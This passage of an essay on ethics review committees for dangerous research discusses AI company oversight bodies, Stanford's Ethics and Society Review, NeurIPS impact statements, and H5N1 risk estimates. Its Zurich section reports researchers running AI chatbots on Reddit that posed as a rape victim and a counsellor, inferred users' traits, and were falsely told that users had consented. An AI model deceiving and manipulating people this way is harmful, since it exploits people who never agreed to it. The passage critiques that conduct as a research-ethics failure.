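Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to be more effective and to be a more credible sign that the company is serious. In 2023 they knew of only one such board, Meta's. A company can still ignore a decision that a contract makes binding, and the worst legal consequence is having to pay for the breach.

There are reasonable arguments for a weaker committee. The law may limit how much power directors can hand over, and the directors remain answerable for the company. A committee with a veto could also block a project by never reaching a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to decide without its advisory group, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

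Letting leadership act without the review committee is sensible in an emergency, when somebody may have to shut down a model before the committee can meet. But the same rule lets leadership go ahead with a release, so stopping work and starting it need different rules. Under US regulations on human subjects, officials at an institution may reject a study that the review board has approved, but may not approve one that the board has rejected. A laboratory can adopt the same rule and add a deadline after which an undecided case goes to the directors.

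A committee that only advises still has some influence. It can publish its decision, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can complain. These methods work less well for dangerous research than for most ethical disputes, because explaining why a project is dangerous may be an information hazard. If members cannot make their case in public, their main remaining option is to resign, which each of them can do only once.

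A company can give its committee more than an advisory role but less than a veto by making the committee's decisions harder to overrule. Schuett and colleagues suggest allowing the directors to override a decision only by the same majority that the committee reached. If seven of nine members voted to refuse a project, 78% of the directors would have to vote to allow it. Making funding conditional on review can also give a committee power without a contract. At Stanford, researchers must go through an ethics review before they receive certain grants.

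Whatever its rule on overruling the committee, the laboratory should record every time somebody does so. The record should include the vote, the minority's view, who overruled the committee and why. Company lawyers may dislike this, because after an accident the record would show who had known about the danger. But it works for the same reason, because people take more care over a decision that has their name on it. If the record stays empty while the company launches projects that the committee has never seen, managers are bypassing the committee.

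### Resources

The laboratory in the earlier example sends 46 projects a year to review, and each takes 20 staff hours. If five committee members share the work equally, each spends four hours on every project, or 184 hours a year, which is about three and a half hours a week. A board that meets twice a year can comment on policy but cannot review projects at that rate. With ten times as many projects, membership becomes a nearly full-time job.

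Budgets for ethics boards range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Meta's board had $20 million a year, or about $900,000 per member, though this also had to cover staff and other costs. A company that funds its board year by year can threaten to cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. Meta reduced this risk by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance.

A review committee usually finds it harder to get information than money. Management may omit information, provide it late or bury the important part in a long document, sometimes unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise committees to combine several sources and check them against each other. A member can sit in on project meetings, and the committee can invite the engineers who ran a test to explain it. Summaries from managers are a poor substitute because managers tend to leave out tests that nearly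 failed.

Outside experts can fill gaps in a committee's knowledge, but the committee gains little by commissioning an audit the company has already ordered. OpenAI, for instance, arranged outside assessments in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A committee in that position would do better to ask for the assessors' full findings and spend its budget on questions they did not cover.

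### Where the last word lies at four AI companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of AI companies' safety policies by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features the policies share. The policies differ in the details, especially on who decides when people disagree.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of directors above it. The group's powers come from the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which may soon be replaced. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

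OpenAI's internal review group consists of senior people from different parts of the company. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the chair and appoints members to one-year terms. The group examines evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. If the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. Leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

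The person who decides on a release also appoints the group that advises on it, and its members need reappointment every year. OpenAI's framework partly offsets this by letting employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so staff can find out if leadership has rejected the group's advice. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and to publish the company's own reasoning for major deployments. The governance rules do not mention recording minority views within the group.

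OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, the group's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk. OpenAI must present important changes to the newer framework to the directors' committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the reasons for them within 30 days.

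It is less clear which decisions must go to the group. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, but that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A laboratory copying this arrangement should list the cases that must always go to its committee.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter sits on that board but not on the commercial company's. He has "full observation rights" on the company's board, including access to safety information, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. He therefore gets information without having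 a commercial director's duties to shareholders. The two boards are not fully separate, because Bret Taylor chairs both.

Accounts differ on whether the committee can delay a release or only request a delay, which a company can refuse. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave it, along with the full board, "authority to delay a release". Fortune (2025) quotes Kolter as saying that it can "request delays", while UNB reports that it can delay or block releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. The directors therefore have the final say if they choose to use it, and otherwise the chief executive does. Kolter would not tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, so the public cannot judge how often it had used its power by then.

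#### Anthropic

Anthropic gives much of the work to one person. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer used the safety assessments to decide whether to approve training or deploying a model, and the chief executive shared in the most important judgements. The officer also handled reports that the company had broken the policy. The directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. The company revises the policy often, so later versions may divide these duties differently.

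A single officer can act quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But no colleague can outvote the officer, and a disagreement is recorded only if someone decides to write it down. The trust is independent, but its main power is over appointments. If it objected to a particular project, it would have to act through the directors.

#### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

At Google DeepMind, an internal Institutional Review Committee oversaw the human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Schuett and colleagues (2023) wrote that its members apparently had other jobs. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains its rules for its most capable models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version in September, and the company updated it in April 2026. Under the February 2025 version, company councils were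 to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but it named several councils only as examples, so an engineer could not tell from those examples which one would make the final decision.

Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee advises the company's leadership. Schuett and colleagues counted 20 members, and the committee regularly invited engineers to its working groups. This gives it good technical information, but executives make the decision. Microsoft's research division has a separate ethics programme with an institutional review board, which protects study participants.

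### Two boards that failed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it about a week later because of disputes over its membership. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial appointees, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. The council's plans to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions were ordinary for an advisory body, and its resources played no part in its failure. A formation committee that consulted staff might have discovered the problem privately. Stronger powers would not have helped, and might have made employees object more, since the disputed members would have had real authority.

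Axon's board accomplished more. It had 11 paid members, published two annual reports and received staff support from an outside organisation, the Policing Project. It lasted three years. In June 2022, Axon announced, without first consulting the board, plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

The board had no binding power, so Axon could announce the drones without its agreement. It was also easy to bypass because it met formally only twice a year, although members had some contact with the company between meetings. The members' resignations were a strong protest, but they left almost nobody to review the company's next idea. Axon replaced the board with a larger council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain, which had the narrower job of giving feedback on a limited number of products.

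A laboratory can avoid Axon's mistake by barring anyone from announcing, funding or starting a flagged project until the committee has made its decision.

### A workable minimum

The two designs below combine ideas from the sources, and the numbers in them are judgements. Both designs assume that a screen has already selected the projects for review.

| Choice | Laboratory of 20 people | Company of thousands |
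|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Review flagged projects before they start and before publication | The same, plus reviews during training and before internal use and release |
| Structure | An internal committee with a one-page charter | A permanent committee with its own staff, reporting to a safety committee of directors |
| Members | A senior researcher from another project, the person in charge of security, and a paid outside specialist | At least nine, including three outsiders, with a small panel for secret or hazardous details |
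| Decisions | The project waits until all three agree | The project waits for a two-thirds vote; split cases go to the directors' committee with both views in writing |
| Overruling | The head of the laboratory can overrule a refusal only in writing, after informing the outsider and the directors | The chief executive can stop approved work, but only the directors' committee can allow refused work, with recorded reasons |
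| Resources | About 60 hours a year and the outsider's fee | About five full-time reviewers and a budget fixed several years ahead |

The hours for the small laboratory assume five flagged projects a year, with each member spending four hours on each. Those for the large company assume 460 flagged projects a year, at 20 hours each. If the company has fewer dangerous projects, it needs fewer reviewers, but it still needs the directors' committee. Without it, the chief executive could overrule every refusal, and the review committee would be only advisory, even if its charter said otherwise.

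On a small laboratory's review committee, the outside member matters most. In a laboratory of 20 people, the other two reviewers are probably friendly with the people whose project they are judging, and the head of the laboratory may be running the project. The head can still overrule the outside member, but not without that member knowing.

Several small laboratories could also share one external committee, which would see more cases and cost each of them less. Direct competitors may not want the same people to read their unpublished plans, so this would probably work best among laboratories in different fields, provided the committee has a specialist in each.

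## Running a review, and the evidence that reviews change research

Since 2020, Stanford University has run the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of faculty members looks for ways a proposed AI project could harm society. The university's human-subjects board does not do this. Stanford has published how the review works and what researchers thought of it.

The panel can require researchers to take part because their funding depends on it. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. A voluntary service would have attracted only people who already cared about the problem. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, their account of the first year, that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without examination by the human-subjects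 board, but researchers often seek funding.

### One project from start to finish

In the first year, a team from medicine and electrical engineering applied for a grant to develop a non-invasive way of sensing stress at work. The team had to submit a statement of about a page with its proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* tells researchers to describe each risk, name a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a design that puts the principle into practice. It also tells them to consider what happens after the research leaves the laboratory, for instance when a company sells the technology. The panel began requiring the commitments because early applicants had named a risk and then simply argued that it was unlikely.

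The stress team wrote that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use its technology for surveillance. It promised to take privacy seriously but proposed no specific way to do so.

HAI judges scientific merit first and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members then read each one. One comes from the project's broad field and the other from a different kind of discipline, since the panel includes anthropologists, historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists. Each reader gives the project a score for concern from 1 to 5, which the researchers never see, and answers three questions in writing:

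- What are the ethical problems and the possible harms to society?
- Have the researchers found a principle or strategy for reducing them?
- Have they built it into the design of the research?

The panel meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores. It then decides which researchers must reply to the comments and which need only read them.

The stress team had to tell the panel which design features would address the risks. After meeting with one of the panel's chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data, but not what it would do about the risks once someone commercialised the technology. It then promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this and recommended the grant.

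That is a weak safeguard, since an employer who wants to monitor staff can copy the sensor and ignore the passage on privacy. Stanford's instructions include a stronger example, in which a team commits to keeping all the data on the user's device. The team's version would then not report to the employer, though other people could still build one that does.

The first round of comments is anonymous, because panel members may be judging their colleagues. A chair then emails the researchers, or meets them if email is not settling the matter, and passes their replies back to the original readers. Finally, the panel sends HAI its recommendation, and the researchers' replies and commitments become an addendum to their statement. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says the exchange takes one to two weeks. The university's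 human-subjects board generally takes four to six weeks to review a complete application, according to Stanford University's *2025-2026 Schedule for Human & Animal Research Compliance Panels* (2025).

Researchers must go back to a human-subjects board if they change a study's design, and the board's approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years. For the Ethics and Society Review, Bernstein and colleagues planned to require only a short update in the annual report that researchers already write for their funder. For dangerous research a year is too long to wait, so any event that calls for a repeat screening, such as the addition of new tools, should also reopen the review. Someone also has to check that researchers have kept their promises, which in the stress project would have meant reading the papers.

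### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams had to reply to its comments, three of them more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, though because so few people answered, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All were willing to submit to the review again, but among those who had not needed to reply to the panel, 37% would do so only if they had to.

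Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four could name a specific part of their research that they had changed, and two of them described major changes. One engineer was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others had just started and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect, and another said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

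These are the researchers' own reports, and nobody had recorded their plans or attitudes before the review. Some might have made the same changes anyway. A few had applied for the grant partly because it came with an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. Researchers on 12 projects did not answer, and they may have had less to report. If the review influenced none of those projects, the share falls from 58% to roughly 38%. Respondents may also have wanted to please a panel that could read their next proposal, although people from outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews. Even a real change to a project's design does not show that the project did less harm.

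A funder could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of its low-risk proposals to review immediately and reviewing the rest six months later. Just before the second review, independent readers would compare the two groups' designs. The funder could not reasonably do this with dangerous projects, which should not start without a review.

The survey suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing the statement. Most projects never had to reply to the panel, so their researchers only wrote a page and read some comments, yet many still said the process had influenced them. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because the team did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. This takes little time, but it probably works only if the team expects somebody to read the result.

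### What the panel noticed

Bernstein and colleagues also counted the issues in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column covers issues the researchers had not already raised.

| Issue | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or participants that do not represent the people affected | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the human-subjects board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
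| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

For dangerous research, the dual-use row matters most. Researchers saw a possible misuse in ten projects, and in eight projects the panel found one that the researchers had missed. Anyone who relied on the researchers' statements alone would have missed a large share of the dual-use risks, even though the researchers knew that a panel would read what they wrote.

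The panel was much better at finding problems than at solving them. It raised new risks in 26 of the 35 projects but suggested ways to reduce a risk in only six. Several researchers complained about this. One, in medicine, said that the hard part was deciding how important each concern was, and that the panel had not helped with it. (Methods for weighing risks come in the next section.)

In a submission to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias at 80%. The submission has no new survey or other measure of whether reviews change research, so the first-year results are still the main evidence.

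It does describe a case closer to dangerous research than the stress sensors. A team wanted to build software that predicts how toxic a new chemical will be. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised someone could use the software to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed more than that. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for help. David Magnus, one of the panel's chairs, told Stanford HAI that requests like this led to a framework for limiting the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review changed what the researchers did, but the panel had to write adequate guidance itself because nobody else had.

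### How far older committees agree

Two committees can look at the same project and reach different decisions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work on institutional review boards, which includes repeated complaints about unreliable reviews and high variance in outcomes. It also cites surveys in which most respondents regarded the boards as useful and necessary. Researchers know less about why the boards differ. Morton (2021) watched committees discuss 17 applications over eight meetings. The resulting paper, *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, notes that few people have looked closely at how reviewers apply their principles in practice.

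Review boards have written rules, decades of practice and the fairly narrow task of deciding whether a study is acceptable for its participants. If they still disagree, committees that judge whether a stranger might misuse a result will probably disagree more. Bernstein and colleagues thought that different members of Stanford's panel would show similar levels of concern about a proposal, but had not yet tested whether the members would raise the same risks. A laboratory can test this by giving the same few proposals to each half of its committee and comparing the answers.

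Biosafety committees have an advantage here because two committees reviewing the same listed microbe start from the same risk group. The risk groups do not help them decide whether a paper about the microbe would be useful to an attacker. Answering that question requires some knowledge of what attackers can already do, which specialists in preventing leaks and infections may lack. The US rule excludes the question from reviews by human-subjects boards.

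People tend to see the risks they have trained for. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the environmental, health and social risks of their proposals. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and said in interviews that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. At Stanford too, researchers filled many of their statements with risks to study participants, which are the human-subjects board's responsibility, and some panel members made the same mistake. A committee that reviews dangerous research therefore needs a specialist in misuse, because experience of ordinary safety reviews may not be enough.

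### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to make every author think about the consequences of their research. Each submitted paper had to include a section on its broader impact, covering both harms and benefits. Very theoretical papers could state that the question did not apply.

The conference did not reject papers solely because of the statements, but reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The process therefore changed the outcome for 11 of the 13 papers, but the authors had already finished the work, and rewriting a statement does not make the research any safer.

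Prunkl and colleagues had doubts about the statements themselves. Some referees complained on social media about their quality, and the National Science Foundation had seen similar problems with the impact sections of its grant applications, which some scientists found confusing or burdensome. Prunkl and colleagues also worried that a short paragraph could give authors and readers a false sense of security, or suggest that anyone can foresee a technology's effects without much study. But they thought the habit of writing statements could lead researchers to choose safer topics. This change would take years to appear, and a count of rejected papers would not reveal it.

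Stanford's statement is also about a page long, but researchers write it before the work begins, must commit to a design, and usually receive comments from two people. NeurIPS had only one of the elements that seem to matter at Stanford, the requirement that everyone write something. Even that was new to many researchers. Almost none of those interviewed at Stanford had been through a structured ethics review before, apart from human-subjects review, and one of the few exceptions was the NeurIPS requirement.

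### The Zurich experiment

Reviewers can raise the right objections early and still not change the research. In 2024 the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences at the University of Zurich reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums, as Ho (2025) reported for the Washington Post.

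The university told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). It said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The team then spent four months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder gives the total as 1,783 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the comments more persuasive, the researchers also used a model to infer users' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. They falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Neither the users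 nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. They also said that telling people an AI had written the comments would have made the study unfeasible. The committee's advice to obey the platform's rules therefore could not be followed with the experiment as designed. If the advice had been binding, the researchers would have had to redesign the study or abandon it. Because it was not, they could go ahead without resolving the conflict, and apparently nobody checked for it before the first comment went online.

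Swiss law may explain why the committee could only advise. According to the University of Zurich's guidance for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the Human Research Act covers studies that aim at general knowledge about human diseases or the human body. Because coverage depends on a study's aim rather than its methods, an experiment on political persuasion would seem to fall outside the act, however much it manipulates people.

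The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics committee replied that the matter had been investigated and the lead researcher formally warned. The moderators then disclosed the experiment to the forum in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised a detailed investigation. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

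Even a committee with a veto might have approved the experiment if it shared the university's view of the risks. After the complaints, the university still told the moderators that the study gave important insights and that its risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks even if these are low.

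The committee could have talked to the moderators, who had helped researchers with earlier studies and would have told it that this design was unacceptable. The moderators also knew that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing how persuasive its models were with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. That method cannot show how people react to a persuasive AI when they don't know it is an AI, but the committee should at least have asked whether it would be enough.

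### Slow, inconsistent and easy to avoid

Researchers have long complained that ethics committees are slow, bureaucratic and likely to give different answers to the same question. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, add that for some people review has become a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before the real work starts. After several rounds of comments in the Ethics and Society Review, one Stanford engineer felt that the questions were never going to change the research and that the panel just wanted an answer on file.

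Delay is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Much of it comes from reviewing harmless projects as closely as dangerous ones, which a tiered system avoids. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes the tiered system used in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020. Applicants filled in a checklist and had to write an annex about any ethical issue they declared. For one group of grants, the funder's staff decided whether proposals with no obvious problem needed a full screening. Two or more outside experts carried out the screening, and only serious or complex cases went on to a detailed assessment.

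Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that Stanford's faculty have to read. The laboratory in the earlier example spends about 930 hours a year reviewing 46 flagged projects. If one person first spent two hours on each project and could clear half of them, the total would fall to about 550 hours. The saving might be smaller in practice, because the first reader would want to be careful with projects that have already failed one screen.

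Deadlines also help, as long as a missed deadline sends the case to the directors and never counts as approval. Stanford's one to two weeks is a realistic target for a moderate-risk project whose researchers answer promptly, but a project that could start an epidemic deserves a longer review.

Precedents make decisions more consistent. New members of Stanford's panel receive old proposals with the comments on them, and applicants now get a list of common risks with examples of how other teams have dealt with them. Several researchers had found the original form too vague, and one had suggested publishing anonymous examples of good statements. But applicants may copy the examples without thinking about their own project. A laboratory that reviews dangerous work also has to remove hazardous details from its precedents, which may leave little to learn from.

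Early consultation probably saves researchers the most time. The Stanford Daily reports that people have asked the Stanford panel for advice on projects outside its grant programme, so at least some researchers see it as more than an obstacle. Bernstein says in Stanford University's *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised that every respondent would submit again. None of the researchers interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have time for a more demanding process.

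Dawson and colleagues would add a review after the research is over. This could make the earlier review less of a formality, since researchers would know that someone would later compare their promises with what they did. It would also help the committee assess its own work. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* calls on ethics committees to test how they add value, including from the researchers' point of view. A committee that kept its predictions and checked them two years later would find out which of its worries had been justified and which harms it had missed.

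Bernstein and colleagues answer concerns about academic freedom by pointing out that a researcher who dislikes the review can look for funding elsewhere. But the panel has no power over anyone who does so, and the researchers with the most reckless projects may be the ones who leave. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie its review to something else teams need, such as permission to hire. For an AI laboratory, computing time would probably work better, because nobody can train a frontier model without a lot of it and the company decides who gets it. A team could then avoid the review only by moving to a competitor.

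## Deciding whether to proceed

Finding a project's risks is easier than deciding whether they are worth taking, as researchers at Stanford complained after their own reviews. The best-documented attempt to settle such a decision by calculation concerns bird flu. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how two teams, led by the virologists Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the H5N1 virus. Fouchier's version could spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu resembles the human disease. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. Their critics feared that a laboratory accident would start one. (The dispute over publishing the results comes later.)

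### Five possible decisions

A committee that can only say yes or no will approve some projects it should have changed. It has at least five options:

1. Let the project proceed under the laboratory's ordinary rules.
2. Let it proceed with conditions, such as better containment or a smaller experiment.
3. Tell the researchers to answer the same question by a safer method.
4. Wait until a named event, such as the end of a safety study.
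5. Stop the project.

Waiting is the option most likely to go wrong, because a pause without a clear end can drag on or lapse. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop making H5N1 more transmissible for 60 days, to allow time to find solutions to the problems their work had raised. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, once it had an oversight framework, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. That pause lasted more than three years, but it had a condition for ending it that people could check. It was also narrow, affecting 18 of more than 250 active federal projects on these viruses by November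 2014.

AI committees face an added difficulty when they wait for evidence. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to look for evidence of biological risk from its models, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A committee that waits for such a study must also hold back the newer models, or the results will be out of date when they arrive.

### Who has to make the case

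In most research, anyone who wants to stop a project has to give a reason, but for dangerous research the researchers should have to justify going ahead, because the people they could harm have not agreed to the risk and usually do not know about it. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, start from the Nuremberg Code, an early statement of the ethics of experiments on people, which requires that an experiment that endangers human life have benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods could not provide. The code protects participants, but *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors think its principles apply to risky research in general. Bystanders arguably have a stronger claim to protection than volunteers, because volunteers gave their consent.

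A committee should require stronger evidence of safety when a project could cause harm that nobody can undo. If it wrongly refuses a project, the team can apply again. If it wrongly approves one that damages a server, the laboratory can repair the server. But nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. It is reasonable to ask researchers to show that a project is probably safe enough when the possible harm is reversible. If the harm would be irreversible, they should show that the project would still be safe even if one of their main assumptions were wrong.

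A committee can be too cautious. Nobody can prove that nothing will go wrong, so a committee that demands such proof is in effect banning the research. The committee should therefore write down what evidence would change its mind. Delay can also do permanent harm if a natural pandemic arrives before the vaccine that the research would have produced. Fouchier argued along these lines, noting that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. But this argument supports an experiment only to the extent that its results would help against the next pandemic.

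### Multiplying out the risk

Expected harm is the probability of a release, times the probability that the release spreads, times the size of the harm if it does. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) calculates this for research on transmissible, virulent flu.

One estimate of pandemic risk takes the probability of release from accident records. Staff in US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of how flu spreads put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

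To estimate the harm, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people, as in past pandemics, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper death rate came from recorded human cases of H5N1. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, but 17 million fits its final result better than 2 million does. The expected toll is therefore about 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

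An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is an average over nearly all years, when nobody dies, and very rare ones, when a great many people do. Ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high. For example, laboratories often do this work under stricter conditions than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The figures might also be too low, since some countries have weaker safety standards and the calculation includes only deaths.

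Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 with the same kind of calculation for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one per 70,000 person-years. He then made three reductions:

- by a factor of ten, for airtight cabinets, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs
- by 65%, because the staff are vaccinated
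- by 80%, because they take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure.

This left less than one infection per million years among the ten people with access. He also divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would limit the worker to one contact or none, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once every 33 billion years.

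| Input | 2014 estimate | 2015 estimate | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | below 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Spread from that worker | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Average time between escapes that spread | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 33 to 400 billion years | about 40 million |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | none given, but lower | unknown |

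The chance of spread accounts for most of the difference, but much of it also comes from three round numbers, the factor of ten for the facility and the two factors of 100. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would fall from 33 billion years to about 330,000, still a few hundred times longer than the shortest interval in the 2014 estimate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to all three of Fouchier's reductions. They called the factor of ten arbitrary and found no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. For vaccines and drugs together, they thought clinical studies supported a five- to eightfold reduction, and only if someone detected the infection early. They pointed out that many of the workers in the accident records had been vaccinated, so Fouchier was counting some of the vaccines' protection twice.

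Their best evidence was three accidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In each, staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly thought it was safe. Quarantine can't help if nobody knows there has been an exposure. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. Even at 5%, the chance of spread could hardly fall below 0.25% to 3%, however well quarantine worked for the detected cases. That is about a thousand times Fouchier's figure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the laboratory would notice an infection in time.

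### What a committee can conclude from estimates this far apart

Averaging the estimates does not help, because the lower one has almost no effect on the result. The average of one in 1,000 and one in 33 billion is about one in 2,000, or half the higher estimate, and it would be almost the same if the lower estimate were a million times smaller.

A better method is to ask how likely Fouchier's reassuring calculation is to be wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby, drawing on earlier work by Toby Ord and colleagues, point out that when a model gives a tiny probability of catastrophe, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger. Suppose a committee is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives his critics' lowest figures the other 1%. The probability of a pandemic is then at least one in a million per laboratory-year, and the expected toll is about 17 deaths. For the expected toll to fall below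 one death, the committee would have to be more than 99.9% sure of Fouchier's calculation.

A clean safety record cannot provide that much confidence. If an event has never happened over a given number of years, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate is about three divided by the number of years. Even 2,044 laboratory-years without an infection would be consistent with a true rate of one infection per 680 laboratory-years.

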